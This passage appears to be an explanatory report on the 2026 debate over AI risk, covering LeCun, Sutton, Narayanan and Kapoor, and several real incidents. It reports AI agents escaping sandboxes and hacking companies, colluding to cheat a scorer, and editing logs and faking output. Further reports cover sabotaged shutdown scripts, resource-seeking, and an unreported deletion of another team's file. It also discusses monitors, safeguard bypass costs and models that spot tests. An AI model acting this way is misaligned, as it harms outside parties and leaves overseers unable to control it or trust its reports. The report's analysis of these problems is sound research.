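By that measure the record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents. In September OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1. Jasper Jackson of Transformer thought this was a good decision, but not one that OpenAI should be making. Yet on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Both companies also released new models within about a week of their calls to slow down, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).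 The releases do not prove bad faith, because a company can slow down without stopping, but outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping its promise unless it has stated a pace.

A commitment made in advance is easier to check. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the July break-in might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did when Nolan wrote about it at the end of the month. If a company announced that its own system had reached such a level and then paused, that would be strong evidence of its sincerity.

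Outside inspectors can also supply evidence. In November OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The arrangement will be most informative when the assessors find something embarrassing, because OpenAI will then have to decide whether to let them publish it and whether to change its plans.

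Lobbying is better evidence of whether the two companies mean their warnings than what they tell investors. Both will have to describe their risks before they sell shares, and investors can sue over misleading statements. But lawyers tend to list every conceivable danger in such documents, so a paragraph about extinction would prove little. A company that wants binding rules should support specific bills that would let officials block its own models, and keep supporting them when they are close to passing. Calling for global standards is a much smaller commitment while the American government refuses to join them.

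## Prize-winners and researchers who think the warnings are mistaken

Some well-known researchers think the laureates and the company heads are frightening people without good reason, but they disagree about why. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks engineers can keep AI under control with ordinary care. Richard Sutton, who won it in 2024, expects AI to outgrow human control and does not think that would be a disaster. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have won neither prize, think control depends more on institutions than on how capable AI becomes. LeCun's and Sutton's views on control contradict each other, so they do not form a single case against the warnings.

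### LeCun on intelligence and the wish for power

LeCun used to be chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He considers talk of extinction by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", so he does not share the suspicion that the warnings are clever advertising. He also blamed "paranoia" among followers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI. Paranoia might explain why some employees are afraid, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

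LeCun made his main argument in 2019 in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a Scientific American article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two evolved together in our species. Our ancestors were social primates whose rank helped them survive and breed, so natural selection favoured both a desire for status and the intelligence to pursue it. AI did not evolve under that pressure. LeCun has since pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and have little interest in dominating one another. In 2024 he told TIME that even among people, the most intelligent are not the ones who want to dominate.

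This is a good reply to Hinton's remark that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. It does not answer the argument from instrumental goals, which Stuart Russell put to LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. Russell said that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that the reason would disappear once the coffee arrived. He added that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without building safeguards into its objective.

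Both sides therefore accept that intelligence alone does not make an agent want power. They disagree about whether engineers can reliably give an agent a reason to let people stop it. In the earlier shutdown example, resisting was worth 0.95 to the agent and accepting the risk of shutdown was worth 0.8. LeCun would add a penalty for resisting to the agent's objective. If the penalty were 0.2, resisting would be worth 0.75, and the agent would accept the risk even if nobody could catch it resisting.

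The difficulty is that the objective has to cover every kind of resistance. If it penalizes disabling a monitor but not making a backup copy on another server, an agent that searches for the best plan will make the copy and still score 0.95.

### Guardrails and jet engines

LeCun set out a design for safer AI in a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". The central part of the design is a world model, which predicts how the agent's surroundings will change after each possible action. A second part scores the predicted results, giving low scores to plans that finish the task and high scores to plans that do harm. The agent then carries out the plan with the lowest total score. LeCun uses the word "guardrails" for the fixed parts of the score that penalize harm. They apply to every plan the agent considers, whereas training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests only makes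 bad answers less likely.

Bengio's Scientist AI would also predict harm and block dangerous actions, but it would be separate from the agent, while LeCun's world model helps the agent reach its goals. Both designs fail if they mispredict harm in a situation unlike those in the training data.

LeCun does not expect engineers to get everything right at the first attempt. At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, the South Korean site iNews24 reported. He also said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take over. Engineers made jet engines reliable over decades by building them, testing them and correcting faults, without having to prove in advance that flying would be safe.

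Hinton and Bengio doubt that AI will allow so many corrections. After a plane crash, investigators can study the wreck and airlines can ground the rest of the fleet, but people may get no second chance with an AI system that has escaped their control. Automated AI research could also greatly shorten the time between generations of systems. The two sides disagree about whether small failures will come early enough for people to learn from them and prevent large ones.

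The incidents of 2026 give LeCun some support, because agents broke out of tests while they were still far from causing a catastrophe. He blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain agents during tests. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" (also reported in Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). A leaky sandbox explains how OpenAI's agents got out, but not why they went on to attack another company, which nobody had asked them to do.

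The aviation comparison also supports regulation. Regulators certify a new airliner before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards. LeCun has long wanted governments to regulate AI products but not research, but a failure during research can now harm outsiders.

### Whether language models are the wrong road

LeCun has a separate reason not to worry. He thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, learn too little about the physical world to ever reach human-level intelligence.

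In 2024 LeCun made a rough comparison between the data used to train a large language model and what a young child sees. A large model at the time was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the eyes send the brain about 20 million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much. However, much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children who are born blind also grow up intelligent, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of what someone can learn. LeCun replies that repetition is useful because it allows a system to learn what to expect.

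His other calculation concerns mistakes. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. In 2023 LeCun concluded from this that language models could not become reliable without a major redesign.

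The formula assumes that a model never notices or repairs a mistake, and later progress has made its conclusion outdated. Agents now often finish day-long software jobs. If one line in a million of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis contained an error that nobody could repair, the chance of completing the proof without such an error would be about one in 24 million. But a computer can check each line, so an error need not ruin the proof.

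In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

LeCun has since narrowed his claim, saying in Seoul that current AI mostly replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. These exceptions matter a great deal for the warnings because automated AI research and cyberattacks both consist largely of programming. A system could therefore be dangerous in both areas without understanding the physical world well enough to clear a dinner table.

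Recent successes in mathematics and programming do not refute what LeCun says about the physical world, since a computer can check a proof or a program but not whether a robot understands an unfamiliar kitchen. He wants robots that can do things nobody trained them to do, by predicting what will happen next. His company, AMI Labs, is building world models for industry, so he would profit if he is right.

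### Sutton's case for letting AI take over, and Barto's for testing it

Sutton also thinks language models are limited, but he is trying to build something more powerful. In July 2026 he left Keen, programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He wants AI that learns continuously on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He objects that they stop learning when their training ends, although the world is too complex to capture in advance.

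That same month, Sutton explained his alternative at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said an agent should learn as a baby does, from its own actions, observations and rewards, and decide for itself which smaller problems to work on. According to the Chinese site ScienceNet, he admitted he could not build this yet and said human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

Hinton and Bengio would find such an agent more worrying than a chatbot because it would pursue rewards and choose its own intermediate goals. It would also keep changing after release, so safety test results would apply only to the agent as it was when tested.

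Sutton does not claim that people will keep control of such agents. He gave a four-step argument in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
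4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AI, or people greatly enhanced by technology, will inevitably succeed present-day humanity. Hinton could accept the last three steps of Sutton's argument, which resemble his own case for alarm. The two differ mainly in their attitude to the outcome. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", Sutton urged people to prepare for the change instead of resisting it. He suggests they could think of AI as humanity's offspring and take pride in it. He also distrusts demands for central control of AI, which remind him of demands for central control of people. Bengio partly shares this concern, since he also fears the concentration of power.

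Some people go further than accepting such a change. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the news site Vox's definition of AI successionists as people who consider AI "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if humanity went extinct. Torres thinks the label hides a larger group of people who reject replacement by machines but hope transformed versions of themselves will replace ordinary people.

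The comparison with offspring assumes that AI would inherit something worth passing on. If training gives a system an aim that nobody intended, the future it creates might contain nothing that people value, so even someone happy to have AI successors should care about alignment. The people who would lose their lives or their say have also not agreed to be succeeded. Sutton's first step is open to doubt too, because countries without a common government have still agreed to limit nuclear and chemical weapons. Even if succession is inevitable, its timing is not fixed, and a delay of a century would matter to everyone now alive.

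Sutton's forecast for human-level AI remains open, since even the shortest of his periods runs to 2031, and no new AI model can settle whether humanity ought to accept a successor. But some recent progress supports him. Reinforcement learning has helped language models improve at mathematics and programming by trial and error, so experience has proved as useful as he said, even in systems he considers incomplete.

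Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton, is more cautious. When they received the award in March 2025, both criticized companies for releasing AI systems without adequate safeguards. Barto told the Financial Times that this was poor engineering practice and compared it to testing a bridge by letting people use it. Sutton dismissed fears for humanity's survival as exaggerated, while Barto stressed that a new technology can have unforeseen consequences.

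Sutton's two views are consistent, because an untested product may hurt many people without threatening humanity's survival. Barto's criticism is close to Bengio's demand that developers show a system is safe before they release it, and it doesn't depend on how likely extinction is.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their view at Princeton University and set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the comparison of AI to a new species and deny that keeping control of it requires a scientific breakthrough or drastic policies.

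Their first argument is that technology spreads slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organizations then have to change how they work before the technology makes much difference. Electricity hardly raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of all working hours.

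Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to keep organizations cautious wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

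*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual impacts would not show that AI continues the pattern of past technologies. AI already does part of the work of AI research, whereas electricity never helped to invent better electricity. Bengio's concern about agents raises a further problem, because a dangerous agent can act from its developer's own computers before any hospital or factory has adopted it. The two sides disagree here about whether AI can cause serious harm before it is widely used.

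The second argument concerns power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and doubt that AI alone will be much more capable.

They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but think people can stop it from gaining dangerous power. For example, engineers can give an agent access only to the files it needs, install automatic cut-offs, and use simpler, more reliable AI to monitor it. In the shutdown example, these measures make resistance harder or more likely to fail, whatever the agent's goals. Bengio and Hinton answer that a sufficiently capable agent could find weaknesses in the measures or persuade people to remove them.

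Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think chance leaves little room for improvement in either. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not contradict them, since chance plays no part in whether a proof is valid, and a mathematician worked on it with Claude. But it does add an important field, mathematics, to the few, chiefly chess, in which they thought machines could far surpass people. They also wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, a judgement that is out of date now that AI can do day-long programming jobs.

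Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at the French research institute Inria, also wants to treat AI as an economic and social phenomenon. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said it was harmful to let such talk dominate public debate. He attributed the fear to young company staff, many of whom he said were not really engineers. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Hinton and Bengio helped invent the technology and OpenAI's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier".

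### A risk that research might rule out

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled whether it was on course to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind an AI catastrophe are true. A 10% estimate for nuclear war is different, because no measurement today can reveal what governments will decide in ten years.

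They doubt those assumptions partly because organizations test a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

Bengio and Hinton object that a capable system might behave well in small tests because it recognizes them as tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that leading models had already shown some deception, but they called it an engineering problem. They expect AI to also help people detect deception, and point out that developers can look inside a model. The two sides disagree about whether detection will improve as fast as the ability to deceive.

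A risk that is speculative in this sense can still be large. If telescope observations had kept indicating a collision, governments would have had good reason to prepare before the last measurement came in. Bengio makes a similar case for precaution with AI, where nobody yet has a comparable way to measure the risk.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

In September 2026, after the agents' escapes, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) revised several parts of the pair's earlier argument. Their original essay said that risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too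 confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at cybersecurity, because they did not account enough for how uneven its abilities are.

These concessions matter because if a company cannot contain its own test agents, there is less reason to trust that institutions will apply the many forms of control the essay describes. Kapoor and Narayanan still think known methods would have prevented the break-in, but they no longer assume those methods will be enough for future agents without more investment. They agree with the scientists who issued the warnings that preventing such incidents is urgent, though they would put additional money into controlling agents before trying to align them.

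They also think one of their predictions has held up. They had expected dangerous behaviour to appear gradually, and the agents came to public attention while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. That is a fair reading of the summer, but it does not show that later agents will be equally clumsy. People are also more likely to discover incidents involving agents that hide badly.

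### Resilience or limits on development

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing society to cope with unforeseen harm. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argue that an AI model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for advertising or fraud, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than restrictions on the model. They would likewise try to stop biological weapons by screening orders for dangerous materials.

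They still favour some regulation. They describe races to cut safety costs as extremely common in industrial history, from steamboats to meatpacking, and credit regulators with ending them. For AI, they prefer separate rules for each use. Regulators of driverless cars, for example, could revoke a company's licence, and companies with poor safety records lost ground to Waymo. Such rules would have done little about the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before any customer had used the system.

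The choice of policy is difficult because some measures help in one possible future and do harm in another.

| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If AI could escape human control |
|---|---|---|
| Limit who can build advanced AI | Concentrates power and deprives defenders of good tools | Leaves fewer dangerous systems to guard |
| Encourage open models | Spreads power and helps defenders | Spreads systems that nobody can recall |
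| Make companies disclose tests and incidents | Helps outsiders find faults | Helps outsiders notice danger earlier |
| Strengthen computer security and biological screening | Protects against misuse | Gives some protection, unless AI finds a way around it |

The last two measures make sense on either view. So does liability, since Kapoor and Narayanan now want the law to make AI companies clearly responsible for what their agents do. They even support standards for how companies are run as a way to "pace the frontier". The LessWrong reply argues that their policies may be right for the opposite reason, that AI is so abnormal that Western countries cannot safely slow down their defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

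The disagreement over limits to development remains. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find and repair weaknesses first. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that better agents would upset this balance in cybersecurity, and they called for urgent action. If attackers gain a lasting advantage, resilience will require more resources and the case for restricting the most capable systems will be stronger.

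In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds unless AI's progress suddenly breaks with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", since he doubts that any single laboratory achievement would transform the economy overnight. Bengio is less worried about how quickly the economy would change than about whether people could still correct the AI systems doing the research.

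## Whether today's AI systems behave as the warnings predicted

Hinton and Bengio predicted in 2024 that AI systems would learn to earn rewards in ways nobody intended, and that capable ones might deceive people, gather resources and resist shutdown. They also expected people to use AI for attacks. At the time they had little evidence from real systems. In 2026 agents from four leading companies broke into computers outside their tests, and researchers measured how often models cheat. The evidence that models cheat is now strong, the evidence that they deceive people is mixed, and there is very little evidence that agents resist shutdown outside laboratory experiments.

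### Two assessments from before the break-ins

In the International AI Safety Report 2026, published that February, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control for good but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers might miss a dangerous ability before release. TechInformed reported that AI could not yet reliably carry out a whole cyberattack without human help.

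The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in early July. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The panel found that nobody can currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That would be true whether the chance of catastrophe was large or small, so the finding is not a forecast. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour. According to the UN's summary, governments are making decisions under "great uncertainty", with evidence that changes rapidly and often conflicts.

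### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online library of AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own test agents had carried out the break-in.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual refusals to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had no direct access to the internet. They reached it through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

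Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had helped one another cheat through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. But they mistakenly expected the automatic scorer to disqualify any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

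Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with its public models. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) counts five customer datasets, which appeared to be related to the test. He adds that the agents may have been able to alter software, though Hugging Face found no altered software that had reached users. The agents also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. The damage was modest and consisted mostly of exposed data and cleanup work.

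Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype that had done most of the hacking, and tightened its controls, which slowed its research. It gave METR and Redwood access to the agents' raw reasoning and did not pay them. However, the agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the intrusion had gone.

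OpenAI staff also missed a chance to prevent the attack. A monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff decided to let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This supports LeCun's complaint about poor engineering and weakens the assumption that people will act on small warnings before a larger failure.

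### Anthropic's three incidents, and others

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude broke into real systems, at three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment left it connected to the internet.

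In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not targeted. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers the pattern encouraging but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

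At first Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later account is more convincing because, in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online even though the testers had deliberately given it internet access. A misconfigured connection therefore cannot explain everything.

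Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests, and it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person.

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the other cases that came to light over the following months. The table gives five that companies confirmed.

| Company | What its AI did | Known harm | What the company did |
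|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hacked three companies during a security test in May | Unauthorised access | Confirmed it in September, after a newspaper asked |
| Meta | Reached the internet from a security test and hacked a company | Unauthorised access | Disclosed it in August and blamed a misconfiguration |
| OpenAI | Entered an Australian portal for health statistics in June | No access to personal information, according to the government | Said its models "took actions we did not intend" |
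| OpenAI | Used several American government websites in unexpected ways | OpenAI found no sign of a compromise | Paused training of its most advanced models |
| Anthropic | Sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing in July | None; the site marked the tip as spam | Began changing its training to make this less likely |

### Acting against instructions

AI systems do things that their developers and users have told them not to do. The most common form is reward hacking, in which a model cheats to pass a check instead of doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do.

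Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The tendency to cheat fell from 33% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more often when told not to.

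Cheating can also spread between agents, as it did on OpenAI's message board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which arguably invited cheating, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. That rose to 94% after they saw a teammate's cheat succeed, but was 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

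To test where such behaviour comes from, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is direct evidence for the first step in Hinton and Bengio's argument, that training with a flawed reward can give a system harmful tendencies its developers never wanted. The experiment used a high concentration of flawed tasks, but such tasks also occur in ordinary training. In the spring Anthropic had found problems, including opportunities to cheat, in over 10% of the training environments it was using.

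Some experts object to calling these agents rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that OpenAI's agent did what people had asked and that "its way out of it was to cheat". Anthropic likewise found no sign that any model in its July incidents was pursuing a goal of its own. Both points count against the idea that AI has rebelled, but they fit the 2024 argument well, because Hinton and Bengio expected trouble from systems that pursue the goal they are given too literally.

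Most everyday misbehaviour does little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints from users. An AI classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of them and as severe in 3.4%. The collection doesn't measure how common misbehaviour is, because it leaves out the times an agent worked as intended.

### Deceiving people

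METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involve some deception as well as overreach. METR looked for bad behaviour, so the list shows that deception happens but not how often. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code in AISI's August tests. According to CyberScoop, AISI also found that models often failed to admit cheating, and that fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them.

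The Hugging Face transcripts are more ambiguous. The agents tried to edit records of their actions, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked output. Yet the fakes that the investigators saw were obvious trial runs, and the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were trying to fool the scoring program. That is less alarming than a plot against people, but people rely on such programs to learn what agents have done, so an agent that fooled the program would have misled OpenAI's staff too.

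Training against deception can also go wrong. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, and it discarded three days of training to remove this and other bad habits. The model had learned to look honest, and Hinton's proposal for caring AI would face the same difficulty, since a model could learn to look caring. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It tries to avoid this because a model might learn to hide what it is doing.

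### Gathering resources and resisting shutdown

Hinton and Bengio predicted that almost any goal would give an AI agent a reason to seek money or access, an idea that sounded abstract in 2024. In one of Anthropic's July incidents, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for the number and failed, then found a free email provider. Some of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to obtain credentials or computing infrastructure they could share. These are small examples of the predicted behavior, and nobody had told the agents to seek money or infrastructure.

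In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish a set of maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind then showed that the resistance disappeared in their version of the test once the instructions clearly put shutdown ahead of the task. This suggests that conflicting instructions, rather than a drive to survive, caused at least part of the behaviour.

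The incidents of 2026 do not show agents resisting shutdown. On the message board, OpenAI's agents recruited "sacrificial" members to end their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. This is the opposite of individual self-preservation, but it is only partly reassuring, because switching off one member does little to stop a group that carries on without it.

METR examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission. They did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust against attempts to shut them down, according to URIBurner's summary of METR's findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. The assessment came before the Hugging Face break-in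 and covered only the models of that time.

### Helping people with attacks

The prediction that people would misuse AI does not depend on AI having goals of its own. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which succeeded in a few cases. People still chose the targets and approved important steps. The February finding that AI needed human help to complete a cyberattack was out of date by July 2026, because Hugging Face described its intruder as autonomous from "end to end". However, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the agents involved, and an ordinary customer would have to defeat those safeguards to mount such an attack.

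Some companies' AI models are harder to misuse than others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. An attacker can choose the weakest model, so one careful company protects the public less than its own results suggest.

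The newest models' safeguards also fail sometimes. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 24 of them on GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an even chance of at least one success. In practice, a company can suspend a suspicious user before they make that many attempts. A user who got past the safeguards would still need materials, equipment and skill to make a weapon. Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that depended on AI.

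Strict safeguards can hinder defenders too. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safeguards blocked their requests for containing real attack code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, and finished in hours what would usually take days. In this case an open model helped the victim, although Bengio's fear that criminals will misuse such models is reasonable.

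### Cheating rates, and models that suspect a test

Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and did not report the deletion. The table gives results for eight of the 20 models, including some reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

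| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from the same company can differ widely too. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as its Gemini 3.8 Flash, though the two may differ in size as well as age. Anthropic's newest model was also the only one that stopped in the company's July incidents, but there were too few incidents to calculate a rate.

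The fall in cheating suggests that developers can reduce misbehaviour while making models more capable. AISI also found that more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and its researchers attributed the cheating to training methods. In Gray Swan's test, the strongest models are among the best behaved, whereas they should be among the worst if misbehaviour were an unavoidable result of intelligence.

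A low rate can still produce many incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated a tenth as often as Gemini 4 Neon, but if companies gave it ten times as much work, it would cheat just as many times. Anthropic's July incidents came from six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and few safety tests are large enough to detect anything so rare.

The figures are also harder to interpret if a model detects signs that it is being tested. In February, Bengio and colleagues found that models were already becoming more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

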